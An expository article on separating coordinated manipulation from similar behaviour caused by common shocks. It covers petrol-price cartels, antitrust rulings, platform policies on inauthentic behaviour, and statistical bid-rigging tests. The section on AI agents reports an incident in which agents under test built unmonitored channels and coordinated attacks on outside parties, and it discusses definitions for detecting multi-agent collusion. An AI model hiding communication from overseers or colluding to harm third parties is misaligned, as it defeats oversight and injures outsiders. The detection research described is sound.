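# Telling coordinated manipulation from legitimate correlated behaviour among agents that face common shocks

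## Why correlated behaviour alone does not show coordination

Agents that act alike may be acting together, or they may be reacting separately to the same thing. Competition authorities face this problem when rival firms charge the same price, market supervisors when traders sell at the same moment, social media platforms when thousands of accounts post the same link within minutes, and operators of AI agents when many programs make the same choice. Here, "agent" means any such firm, trader, account or piece of software.

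Agents coordinate when they act together through agreement, communication or shared direction, whether or not this does harm. This becomes coordinated manipulation when the purpose is to distort an outcome, such as a price or a vote, while the participants appear independent. The main innocent explanation for similar behaviour is a common shock, an event or condition that affects many agents at once, such as a news story, a cost increase or a viral post.

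Suppose that every petrol station in a town raises its price by the same amount on the same morning. The wholesale price may have gone up the night before, or the owners may have phoned each other. The prices would look the same either way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, discusses this case in its guidance on price fixing. It says the rise could come from an agreement or from separate reactions to market conditions, and that it might be a violation if there is evidence that the operators talked and settled on a common plan.

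Identical prices can result from collusion, but they can also result from public information and intense competition, as Boyer (2021) notes in *The Retail Gasoline Price-Fixing Cartel in Québec*, writing as the economist who testified for the prosecution. Retailers in parts of Quebec phoned each other to agree on a price and a time to change it, according to the journalist Park in *Gasoline price-fixing charged in Quebec*, and investigators thought that 21 of the 22 stations in Thetford Mines had taken part. Canada's Competition Bureau intercepted some 200,000 calls over two years. The wiretaps established that a conspiracy existed, and the price analysis was meant to show that it had raised prices. When the Competition Bureau (2012) announced charges against one of the companies, it also said that high or identical prices are not in themselves evidence of a crime.

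### Where similar behaviour comes from

A common shock can lead agents to behave alike without any contact between them. In the FTC's example, a drought reduces the supply of wheat, and every affected farmer is likely to get a higher price.

Shared design or ownership can also make agents behave alike. Two petrol stations in one chain may get their prices from the same head office. Two traders may run the same purchased algorithm, and two AI agents may run on the same model, so that the same input leads to much the same output. The chain is lawfully coordinating its own stations, but two rivals that bought the same software may never have dealt with each other.

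Imitation can also make agents behave alike. A petrol station has a strong reason to watch its neighbours. Boyer cites an estimate that a single station's price elasticity can reach −18, which means that the station loses roughly 18 per cent of its sales if it raises its price by 1 per cent while its rivals' prices stay the same. Stations post their prices on large signs, so each can follow the others without communicating. The FTC advises that matching a competitor's price is lawful as long as the competitors have not agreed to do so.

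Most Norwegian fuel stations seem to raise their prices within a few hours of each other, on days that vary from week to week, and then lower them at different speeds in different places. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Konkurransetilsynet* reported this in 2026 from an analysis by Konkurransetilsynet, the Norwegian competition authority. In another Teknisk Ukeblad report, from before the analysis was finished, the authority described the rises as tacit coordination, in which the chains act collectively by following one another's prices, although price cooperation is illegal only if the companies have agreed on it. The head of the industry association rejected the criticism and said that competition was strong. When purchase costs rose in March and April, the chains began raising prices more often, so a common shock and mutual observation probably both affected prices in the same weeks.

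Agreement can produce the same joint jump, but it can also produce less similarity than one would expect. In *Collusion with Asymmetric Retailers*, Clark and Houde (2013) used extracts of conversations in court documents to work out how the Quebec cartels held together. Members differed in costs and network size, and the arrangement had to favour the stronger ones. It did so through delays in adjusting prices, since a retailer that raises its price after the others picks up customers while its price is lower. A test based only on simultaneous moves could therefore miss these cartels and flag Norwegian stations that may never have communicated.

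Coordination can also be legitimate. Protest movements, including those of the Arab Spring, have organised through social media. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026) stress in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* that people with very different motives use the same techniques. Evidence that accounts worked together is therefore not enough to show manipulation, and what counts as manipulation depends on the law or the platform's rules.

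### The shock-plus-residual model

How much similarity does a common shock produce by itself? A simple model gives a number. Write the behaviour of agent $i$ at time $t$, say a station's price on a given day, as

$$y_{it} = a_i + s_t + e_{it}$$

Here $a_i$ stands for the agent's lasting characteristics (a motorway station is always more expensive), $s_t$ is the common shock on that day, and $e_{it}$ is the residual, which is what remains after the analyst has modelled and subtracted the known influences. The effect of a broken pump or a manager's whim would end up in the residual.

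Assume that the residuals of different stations are independent of each other and of the shock, so that nobody is coordinating. Any two stations' prices still move together, because both contain $s_t$. Their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their own means, equals the variance of the shock, $\sigma_s^2$. The variance of each station's price is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the residual. The fixed term $a_i$ drops out, since it never changes. Dividing one by the other gives the correlation:

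$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, derives the same formula for people in groups of two, with the weather in a village as an example of a shared influence. If the shock and the residual have equal variance, every pair of stations in town has a correlation of 1/(1+1), or 0.5, even though no station responds to another. If the shock varies nine times as much as the residual, the correlation is 0.9. A station correlates more strongly with the group average than with any single station, because averaging cancels most of the residuals and leaves the shock. With 20 stations and equal variances, one station's correlation with the average of the other 19 is about 0.69.

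If the stations agree, the agreement adds another term that they all share. Suppose this term is independent of the shock, and the variances are 1 for the shock, 0.5 for the agreement and 0.5 for the rest of the residual. The correlation is then 1.5/2, or 0.75. A town with no agreement, a shock variance of 1.5 and a residual variance of 0.5 has the same correlation, so nobody could tell the two towns apart by the correlation alone. A separate measurement of the shock, such as a series of wholesale prices, would help, because the analyst could subtract it and look at what is left.

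Angrist thinks researchers have mistaken shared circumstances for influence. Dartmouth College matches first-year roommates at random within blocks of students who stated similar preferences. Among 1,589 of these students, roommates' grades were clearly correlated (regression coefficient 0.11). Yet a roommate's entrance-test score, from before the two met, had no detectable relation to a student's grades (−0.003, standard error 0.010), while the student's own score predicted them well. Angrist concludes that common circumstances account for the correlation in grades. However, a roommate might affect grades through habits that no entrance test measures. Bruce Sacerdote, who first studied these students, interpreted the same correlation as peer influence.

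Christakis and Fowler reported in 2007 that obesity correlates among friends, and took this as a sign that it spreads socially. According to Angrist, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher then found that acne, headaches and height also correlate among friends, even though height does not spread from one friend to another.

### Common causes and conditional independence

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the general form of this reasoning in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956. Suppose two events occur together more often than their separate frequencies would lead one to expect. According to his common cause principle, either one event causes the other or both have an earlier cause in common, and with that common cause held fixed the correlation disappears. The disappearance is called conditional independence, and in symbols it reads

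$$p(A \cap B \mid C) = p(A \mid C)\,p(B \mid C)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two events and $C$ is the common cause. The same must hold when $C$ is absent. In the petrol case, take only the mornings after a given rise in the wholesale price. If the stations are independent apart from that, knowing that one of them raised its price is no help in predicting whether another did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical version of Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, which makes 0.17 overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9 per cent, of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The excess disappears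 when bad-food nights and other nights are considered separately. Both actors are ill on 64 per cent of bad-food nights and 1 per cent of the others, exactly the rates expected from independent illnesses (0.8 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.1).

When both are ill on the same night, the probability that the food was bad is 0.064/0.073, or about 0.88, so about one double illness in eight is a coincidence. The principle supports inferring a kind of cause from a repeated pattern, but it does not settle what happened on a particular night or a particular morning at the pumps.

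An agreement is itself a common cause, so the principle does not favour innocent explanations. An analyst can apply it by holding the known shocks fixed and checking whether the correlation remains. If it does, something else connects the agents, which may be an agreement or a shock the analyst left out. Recording a shock too coarsely also leaves the agents correlated. If the data show only whether the wholesale price rose, and not by how much, stations' prices will still move together on the days it rose, because large rises push all of them up more than small ones. Controls are never perfect in practice, so some correlation nearly always remains.

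Philosophers have also looked for cases in which the principle fails outright. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process works 80 per cent of the time and, whenever it works, yields both a useful chemical and a pollutant. Once the process starts, the two appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 that independence would require. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, but software can come close to it. A pricing service might draw one random number a day and send the resulting price to every client. An analyst who knew which firms subscribed, but not the number, would find their prices correlated even after allowing for the subscription.

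### The reflection problem

An analyst can hold a shock fixed only if they know what it was. Often they have only a record of what the members of a group did. The economist Charles Manski named the resulting difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or both respond to some outside stimulus. Watching for longer would not help, because this is a problem of identification, meaning that it would persist even with unlimited data.

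Manski (2000), in *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions*, distinguishes three reasons why members of a group behave alike. With endogenous interactions, each member's behaviour depends on what the group does, as when petrol stations follow the average price. With contextual interactions, it depends on the group's given characteristics, as when a station might price differently because its rivals belong to large chains. With correlated effects, members behave alike because they resemble each other or face the same conditions, without any influence between them.

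The algebra goes back to Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, and a stripped-down case is enough to see the trouble. Let each station's price rise $y$ depend on the average rise in the town, $\bar y$, and on a rise $z$ in the wholesale cost that is the same for everyone:

$$y = \beta \bar y + \gamma z$$

The number $\beta$ measures mutual influence and $\gamma$ the direct response to cost. All stations then raise their prices equally, so $y$ equals $\bar y$, and solving the equation gives

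$$\bar y = \frac{\gamma}{1-\beta}\, z$$

Suppose the wholesale cost and every pump price rise by 4 cents. With $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, each station passes on its full cost increase and ignores its neighbours. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, each station passes on 2 cents of the cost increase and adds half of the average price rise, which is another 2 cents. Both cases produce the same price records every day.

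The analyst can solve this problem only with further information, such as how individual circumstances vary. If costs differ among the stations of a town, and average costs differ between towns, the analyst may be able to estimate $\beta$. Manski's condition is that group membership and individual circumstances be "moderately" related. The analyst can also assume that stations react to each other after a delay, which works if the length of the delay is already known. Manski puts more hope in experiments and in asking people directly about their preferences and expectations. The Quebec investigators used wiretaps, which in a sense gave them the same kind of direct evidence as asking.

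The problem is worse when nobody knows who belongs to the group. Manski and Angrist both prove that regressing each agent's behaviour on the average of its own group gives a coefficient of exactly one, however the agents are grouped. Such a regression therefore cannot show that accounts "follow" their cluster, because arithmetic guarantees the same result for any choice of clusters.

Even a full solution would only separate the agents' influence on each other from the effects of shared circumstances. It would not distinguish imitation from agreement, because both are forms of influence. Norway's competition authority is in roughly this position. It believes that the fuel chains follow each other's prices, but even if that is correct, it does not establish that they agreed to do so.

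### Counting a test's mistakes

Similarity can still be useful as a screen, a statistical check that selects cases for investigation but does not by itself prove wrongdoing. A screen can flag agents that did not coordinate or miss agents that did. In an invented example, petrol prices jumped in a town on 1,000 mornings, 100 of them after a private agreement, and a screen flags a morning if all the stations raised their prices within the same hour.

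| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No agreement | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of coordinated cases that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Statisticians call the corresponding probability power. A cartel that staggered its price rises, as the Quebec retailers did, would be among the 20 misses. The false-positive rate is the share of uncoordinated cases that the test flags, which is 180 of 900, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are coordinated, which is 80 of 260, or about 31 per cent.

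The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of uncoordinated cases that the test flags, while precision is the share of flagged cases that are coordinated. In this table, the false-positive rate is 20 per cent, but more than two in three flags fall on mornings without coordination. An investigator who hears only the false-positive rate may wrongly suppose that four flags in five are correct. Precision falls as coordination becomes rarer, even if the test stays the same.

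Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, for instance the number of minutes between the first and the last price change, and the investigator chooses a cut-off. A stricter cut-off brings fewer false positives and usually lower recall. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) rates the score without fixing a cut-off. It is the probability that the test scores a random coordinated case above a random uncoordinated one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The flag in the table, treated as a crude score, has an AUROC of 0.80, which looks fairly good even though most of the flags fall on mornings when there was no agreement.

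## Deciding what would count as coordination

In the table of petrol prices, a morning counted as coordinated only if the stations had a private agreement. Suppose that on 150 of the 900 mornings without one, the stations followed whichever of them changed its sign first, and that the screen flagged 120 of those mornings. An analyst who regards following as coordination has to move all 150 to the coordinated row. Precision then rises from 31 to 77 per cent and the false-positive rate falls from 20 to 8 per cent, while recall stays at 80 per cent, even though the prices and flags are the same. An analyst who chooses the definition after seeing the flags can therefore make the same screen look poor or quite good, so the definition has to be chosen before the flags are seen.

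### Agreement and parallel conduct in competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Rivals that independently decide to keep prices high do not break it, even if each expects the others to do the same. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It is most likely in markets with few sellers, because each knows the others will notice a price cut and match it.

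Conspirators seldom leave direct evidence. *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox* (Leslie, 2025) lists code names, sham trade associations and fabricated documents among their precautions, and cites estimates that authorities investigate or prosecute only about one price-fixing conspiracy in ten. US courts therefore accept circumstantial evidence. The plaintiff first shows that the defendants acted in parallel, usually by raising prices by similar amounts at about the same time. The plaintiff must then offer "plus factors", further facts that make an agreement more likely than separate decisions. A standard example, from Page's *Communication and Concerted Action*, is conduct that would be against a firm's interest unless its rivals had agreed to it. Courts have recognised dozens of plus factors without settling on a full list, and are supposed to weigh the factors together.

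How much should each one count? Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, complain that the usual lists do not say, and propose ranking the factors with basic probability theory. Let $K$ stand for collusion, $N$ for its absence and $E$ for the evidence. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(K \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid K)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

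The left side is the odds of collusion after seeing the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction is the weight of the evidence, which is large only if the evidence would be rare among firms that do not collude. Kovacic and colleagues quote a federal appeals court that reasoned this way about suppliers to Alabama municipalities. The suppliers could have reached high and rising prices lawfully by following a leader. But the court thought it almost impossible for them to have also kept the same distribution of contracts year after year without communicating, presumably because towns facing rising prices would have turned to other bidders.

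Some facts make both collusion and innocent parallel pricing more likely. A small number of sellers makes a cartel easier to negotiate and to hide, so courts have long treated it as a plus factor. It also makes parallel prices more likely without a cartel, and Leslie objects that several courts now treat it mainly as an innocent explanation. The two effects can nearly cancel, as in an invented example where collusion always produces parallel prices. Among markets with many sellers, 2 per cent are collusive and 10 per cent of the rest have parallel prices, so the probability of collusion, given parallel prices, is 17 per cent. Among markets with few sellers, the figures are 10 and 50 per cent, and the probability is 18 per cent.

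Leslie's stronger complaint is that judges also use the small number of sellers to discount plus factors that have nothing to do with that number. The formula supports Leslie here. A fact that is 20 times as likely among colluding firms as among firms that merely watch each other raises the 18 per cent to 82 per cent, however few sellers there are. In a real case, the parties dispute whether the fact is that much rarer among firms that only watch each other, and nobody has a table of such frequencies.

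### Two rulings on innocent explanations

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court of the United States considered how much a plaintiff must allege before a case can proceed. Telephone subscribers had sued the regional companies, which the subscribers said controlled at least 90 per cent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. A 1996 law had opened these markets to new competitors. Each company obstructed the newcomers in its own region, and none seriously tried to enter a neighbour's. The subscribers inferred that the companies had agreed to obstruct newcomers and to stay out of each other's regions.

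The Court ordered the complaint dismissed. Each company had its own reason to resist newcomers, whatever the others did, and former monopolists could be expected to stay on their own territory and assume that their neighbours would do the same. A complaint has to contain facts that suggest an agreement, not just facts that are consistent with one. The justices were partly concerned that the expense of gathering evidence can push defendants into settling weak claims. They did not decide whether the companies had acted independently, because the case never reached that stage.

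The opinion also records that both sides accepted parallel conduct as suggestive of coordination if several competitors made complex and unprecedented changes to their pricing structure at the very same time, "for no other discernible reason". To match this example, the plaintiff would have to describe behaviour that no known common shock explains.

European law has a somewhat wider category than agreement, the "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In 1984 the European Commission found that 40 wood pulp producers and three trade associations had concerted on prices, and it fined 36 of the 43. The producers announced their prices every quarter, at nearly the same time, and the prices were often identical. From the third quarter of 1979 to the third quarter of 1981, all the producers announced the same prices. The Commission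 argued that the producers had such different costs that they would have charged different prices if they had acted independently.

The European Court of Justice, in *A. Ahlström Osakeyhtiö and others v Commission of the European Communities* (1993), usually known as the *Wood Pulp* judgment, held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if concertation is "the only plausible explanation". It asked two experts to examine the market, and they had an answer to each part of the Commission's case:

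- Paper makers had themselves asked for the early announcements. Pulp made up 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of paper, and they wanted to know their costs in advance.
- The announcements came close together because news travelled fast. Buyers dealt with several producers and told them what their rivals were charging, some agents worked for more than one producer, and the trade press was active. A new price was known across the market within days, if not hours.
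- Prices stayed identical because nobody gained by moving alone. A producer that raised its price expected to lose customers, and one that cut it expected the others to follow.

The experts also found evidence against a cartel. Market shares had shifted, and producers outside the alleged group supplied about 40 per cent of the pulp used in the Community. The Commission replied that these outsiders had merely followed the others' prices. The Court rejected this as inconsistent, because the Commission had treated identical prices as proof against the firms it accused. The experts thought normal market forces were a more plausible explanation than concertation, though the Court's test required only a plausible one. The Court annulled the Commission's finding of general concertation on announced prices.

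The Commission had telexes and other documents showing contacts between some producers. The Court excluded them because the Commission could not specify who had coordinated with whom, or when, and the identity of the participants is part of the offence. A statistical test that shows only that someone in a market is coordinating would have the same problem.

The Court did find that one group of American producers had concerted on announced prices. Their export association's written policy provided for meetings at which members unanimously set recommended prices, and members had to give notice before departing from them. The Court found concertation even though members did not always keep to the recommendations. US law expressly allowed such associations to agree on export prices, so the same meetings were lawful in the US but an infringement under the law the Court applied, a difference that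 no analysis of the prices could have revealed.

### Deception on online platforms

In 2018 Facebook, now part of Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A 2019 revision, which Mannocci and colleagues reproduce, covers multiple accounts, pages, groups or events that act in concert to mislead people or the company, with fake accounts central to the operation. The content can still be true, and one person can run all the accounts, so the users need not have agreed on anything.

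This policy mostly does not cover people who organise under their own names, even when they set out to distort something. In June 2020 many teenagers used TikTok to organise mass reservations for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend. They misled the campaign into expecting a larger crowd and left it with rows of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said that the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers neither used fake accounts nor tried to mislead Facebook's users.

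Activists can have good reasons to break a rule against deception. Some participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape surveillance and reprisals. Mannocci and colleagues class this activity as inauthentic but harmless, treating authenticity and harm as separate dimensions. In 2021 Meta added a category, "coordinated social harm", for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules in order to cause harm. This category covers harmful coordination that a rule against deception would miss, but applying it requires a judgement about harm, which is often contested. For example, a company targeted by a boycott may see it as an attack, while supporters consider it legitimate protest.

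Fans may rush to defend a celebrity without having agreed to do so, and their posts then arrive in a burst much like that of a directed campaign, so it is often unclear whether anyone organised them. In *The Coordination Assessment*, a guide for investigators published by the research group EU DisinfoLab, Grégoire (2021) warns that judging by behaviour alone will produce false positives, because nearly everything people do on social networks can resemble coordination. Grégoire also reports that in 2019 the review site Yelp removed more than 1,100 reviews that fans had written to defend their favourite celebrities, on the ground that the reviews were not based on first-hand experience as customers. Yelp could apply that rule without deciding whether the fans had coordinated or whether their accounts were genuine.

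Platforms also disagree about the same campaign. Google and Twitter both classified Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit noticed that the material was one-sided and low-quality but did not think it broke the rules. Academic researchers often avoid the problem by defining coordination as whatever their method detects, such as an "unexpected" similarity between users or a "surprising lack of independence". Such a definition is easy to apply, but it doesn't specify what the analyst should have expected, so both a viral post and a conspiracy could meet it.

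### Communication and harm among AI agents

For AI agents, the law's search for a shared understanding is awkward, since it is not clear what it would mean for two programs to have one. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, define collusion through contact and harm instead. Their full definition has three conditions. All members of a group of two or more agents must have communicated with each other, the communication must lead each of them to take a harmful action, and an agent must be one that would not have taken this action without the communication. Checking the last condition means rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible, so they drop it from their working definition. In symbols, a group $G$ colludes at time $t$ if

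$$i_{\le t}(G) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad a_i = a_{\text{self}} \ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ in } G$$

The first part means that every pair of agents in the group has been in contact by time $t$. In the second part, $a_i$ is the action of agent $i$, and $a_{\text{self}}$ is an action that benefits the group but harms other agents or outside parties. An external party, such as the platform operator, decides which actions qualify.

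Contact here includes messages passed through intermediaries and even observing another agent's past actions. If the Norwegian fuel stations were AI agents, reading each other's price signs would satisfy the first condition. A regulator who classed their price rises as harmful would then have a case of collusion under this definition, though competition law would still require an agreement.

Without the causal condition, the definition can also count responses to a common shock as coordination. Suppose two purchasing agents exchange routine messages about deliveries. Later, both receive the same false report that a supplier is bankrupt and cancel their orders, which the operator classes as harmful. Both parts of the formula hold, although neither agent influenced the other. The verbal form of the working definition is a little stricter because it requires the messages and harmful actions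 to be correlated. Rose and colleagues mention a stronger alternative that would require earlier messages to help predict later harmful actions. This would probably exclude the two purchasing agents, but not a pair whose messages and cancellations were both reactions to the same unfolding news.

Other definitions do not require communication. Rose and colleagues discuss one from 2023 by Foxabbott and colleagues, who argue that collusion is harmful with or without a secret agreement, and who do not want to attribute intentions to artificial systems. Foxabbott and colleagues compare two ways that all the agents might behave in the same situation. The second is collusive relative to the first if there are at least two colluders, all of them are better off under it, and every victim is worse off. Two pricing programs that arrived at high prices without contact, perhaps because they run on the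 same model, could meet this test.

Under a harm-based definition, the analyst has to compare how agents behaved during a shock with how they would otherwise have behaved during the same shock. Wheat farmers who gain from a drought while their customers lose therefore do not automatically count as coordinating. The verdict depends on which alternative behaviour the analyst chooses for the comparison, so that alternative needs to be credible.

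Rose and colleagues object that this approach presupposes known preferences, which language models may not have in any consistent form. They also think that without communication there is only coordination, by which they mean agents making the same choice to their own advantage, with or without contact. They point to a recent incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on outside parties. The attacks plainly harmed the company Hugging Face, but it was hard to say in what sense the agents were better off. But a lack of contact between two pricing programs may not reassure someone who has to protect customers from high prices.

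### What the analyst has to prove

The table sets out what each definition requires. "Dependence" means that the agents' behaviour remains linked after the analyst has allowed for common shocks.

| Definition | Dependence | Communication | Intent | Deception | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on price fixing | Parallel conduct is the usual first step | Not as such, but an agreement is necessary | A shared understanding | No | Only to recover damages |
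| EU law on concerted practices | Can serve as evidence if nothing else explains it | Some form of practical cooperation | Cooperation must be knowing | No | Not if the purpose was to restrict competition |
| Meta, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (2019) | Accounts act in concert | No | To mislead | Yes, mainly through fake accounts | No |
| Meta, coordinated social harm (2021) | Users organise | Implied by organising | To cause harm | No | Rule-breaking aimed at harm |
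| Rose and colleagues, working definition | Messages correlate with harmful actions | Yes, including observation | No | No | Yes, as an outside party judges it |
| Foxabbott and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes, with a gain for every colluder |

Behavioural statistics can measure dependence directly, and most methods for detecting coordination do so in some form. These statistics can also help assess harm if there is a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The price analysis in the Quebec petrol case was meant to do this.

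Communication is harder to establish from behaviour alone. A pattern like the frozen municipal contracts in Alabama can make it very likely that the firms communicated, but it does not show what they said or who said it. Operators of AI agents may be able to read the agents' messages, in which case they have less need to infer communication from behaviour.

Statistics on joint behaviour are weak evidence of intent or deception. Ten accounts that post the same link within three seconds may belong to one person or to ten, and finding out requires registration records, technical traces or an investigator. Mannocci and colleagues therefore separate detecting a coordinated group, which relies on its actions, from later work to establish who its members are and what they want.

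## Subtracting the common shock and testing what remains

After an analyst subtracts the common shock, the agents' residuals should no longer move together unless something else connects them. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) presents two tests based on this idea to detect bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing for a contract agree on who will win it. The other firms may submit deliberately high "cover bids" to make the tender look competitive.

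### Two tests for sealed bids

In a typical public tender, each firm submits a sealed price, and the lowest bidder gets the contract at that price. A firm knows its own cost but not its rivals' costs. If firm $i$ has cost $c_i$ and bids $b_i$, its expected profit is

$$(b_i - c_i)\,Q_i(b_i)$$

where $Q_i(b_i)$ is the probability that every rival bids more. Part of the cost is public knowledge. Bajari and Ye give the example

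$$c_i = a + \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $a$ covers whatever affects all firms alike, such as the length of the road, $d_i$ is the distance from firm $i$ to the site, $\beta$ is the cost of transport per mile, and $\varepsilon_i$ is known only to the firm. A longer road raises everyone's bid, so the raw bids are correlated even if nobody colludes. But competing firms do not know each other's $\varepsilon_i$. Once the analyst holds the public information $z$ fixed, one firm's bid should therefore be no help in predicting another's. This is conditional independence again, now for whole distributions of bids:

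$$G(b_1, \dots, b_N; z) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} G_i(b_i; z)$$

On the left is the joint distribution of all the bids, and on the right is the product of the firms' separate distributions.

The second test concerns exchangeability, which means that only a firm's circumstances should matter, and not its name. If two firms swapped distances and workloads, they should also swap bidding behaviour. For two firms, the condition is

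$$G_1(b; z_1, z_2) = G_2(b; z_2, z_1)$$

where the first entry after the semicolon belongs to firm 1 and the second to firm 2. Collusion can break this condition because a cartel member has no reason to cut its price when the nearby rival is a fellow member.

Bajari and Ye tried both tests on seal coating, a treatment that gives a worn road a new surface of oil and crushed rock. Their data covered 495 public contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998, worth $92.8 million in all. For 138 of these they had an engineer's estimate of the cost and the other information they needed, which gave them 450 bids. They modelled the bid of each of the 11 largest firms as

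$$\frac{b_{it}}{E_t} = \beta_{0i} + \beta_{1i} D_{it} + \beta_{2i} K_{it} + \beta_{3i} F_{it} + \beta_{4i} M_{it} + \beta_5 S_{it} + \delta_t + e_{it}$$

- $E_t$ is the engineer's estimate for contract $t$.
- $D_{it}$ is the logarithm of the firm's distance from the site, and $M_{it}$ is the same for its nearest rival.
- $K_{it}$ is the share of the firm's capacity already in use, and $F_{it}$ is the free capacity of the rival that has the most.
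- $S_{it}$ is the share of the firm's past work that it did in the same state.
- $\delta_t$ is a separate constant for each contract, which picks up anything that moved all the bids on that contract together.

In a simpler version with the same coefficients for every firm, doubling the distance raised a bid by about 3 per cent of the engineer's estimate, and a fully booked firm bid higher than an idle one by about 17 per cent of the estimate. Competing firms would bid this way.

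To test independence, Bajari and Ye took every pair of large firms that had bid on at least four of the same contracts and computed the correlation $r$ between their residuals. With $n$ shared contracts, the statistic

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-3}}{2} \ln \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

has roughly a standard normal distribution if the true correlation is zero, so a value beyond ±1.96 counts as a failure at the 5 per cent level. For exchangeability, they checked whether the two firms in a pair had the same four coefficients $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$.

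Four of the 23 pairs failed the independence test, and one pair failed the exchangeability test. At the 5 per cent level, about one failure in each set of 23 tests would be unsurprising even if every firm competed. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the failing pairs, which had met only two or three times a year and, according to people in the industry, worked in different submarkets. Two pairs remained. The residuals of firms 2 and 4 had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 contracts, and firms 2 and 5 responded differently to the same conditions. The owner of firm 2 had been sentenced to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s, and the owner of firm 5 had been fined for it.

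A negative correlation fits a scheme of cover bids, because one firm has to bid high when the other bids low. Bajari and Ye could not think of an omitted cost that would push two firms' bids apart. However, the contract constants could produce a negative correlation even if the firms bid independently, because they force the residuals on each contract to add up to zero. If three firms bid, and their true errors are independent and equally variable, any two of the estimated residuals have a correlation of −0.5. Three was the most common number of bids in this market. Much of the negative correlation between firms 2 and 4 may therefore come from the method, although firms 2 and 5 met even more often and had a correlation of only −0.15.

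Bajari and Ye asked two owner-operators with more than 50 years of combined experience what profit margins were plausible in the trade, then compared a model of competition with models in which each suspect pair colluded. The collusive models implied margins far above what the two experts believed, so the competitive model ended up with a probability close to 1, and Bajari and Ye did not accuse anyone. This result depends heavily on the experts' honesty and judgement, since they worked in the industry under suspicion.

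### When the controls miss part of the shock

Bajari and Ye's first attempt had left out $S_{it}$, the firm's experience in the state, and a large number of pairs failed both tests. When they described the pattern to contractors, the contractors immediately said that knowing a state's regulations mattered. The pairs had failed because the analysts did not know this about road building, and they could have missed other things too. For example, if two firms always ask the same subcontractor for a quote and a third firm does not, the quote will push the first two firms' residuals up and down together.

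Controls can be good and still leave enough of the shock behind to cause a false alarm. Suppose the shock and each agent's residual both have variance 1, as in the petrol town where every pair of stations had a correlation of 0.5. The analyst's controls capture 80 per cent of the shock's variance, which would please most economists. The remaining 0.2 is still common to all the agents, so the correlation after adjustment is

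$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.17$$

Although this correlation is small and nobody coordinated, a test would reject independence with great confidence. Over 1,000 rounds, the standard error of a correlation near zero, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is about 0.03, so the result is about 5 standard errors from zero.

More data make this worse. After 100 rounds, the same pair would usually pass, but after 10,000 rounds the correlation would be about 17 standard errors from zero. Slightly better controls would not be enough either. If they captured 93 per cent of the shock's variance, a test at the 5 per cent level would still flag about half of all innocent pairs after 1,000 rounds. The test checks whether the correlation is exactly zero, and among agents in the same market it almost never is. Bajari and Ye therefore advise looking at the size of a correlation as well as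 its statistical significance, and worrying more about 0.8 than about 0.2. The correlation that remains among lawful agents after controlling for everything observable is known as ambient dependence. An analyst can try to measure it in a live market instead of assuming it is zero.

The pattern of failures across pairs of firms can help distinguish a leftover shock from a cartel. A leftover shock that reaches everyone makes nearly every pair fail, while a cartel of a few firms should leave the outsiders' bids independent of each other. Bajari and Ye prove that the outsiders' bids are independent if the cartel maximises its members' joint profit and the analyst also controls for the cartel's costs. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applied the tests to 14 frequent bidders in another procurement market and rejected independence for almost all of them. Such a result could come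 from a very large cartel or from one missing control, and the test statistics alone are not enough to tell which. A shock that reaches only some firms, like the shared subcontractor, is even harder to distinguish from collusion, because it produces the same pattern as a small cartel.

### A cartel that passed

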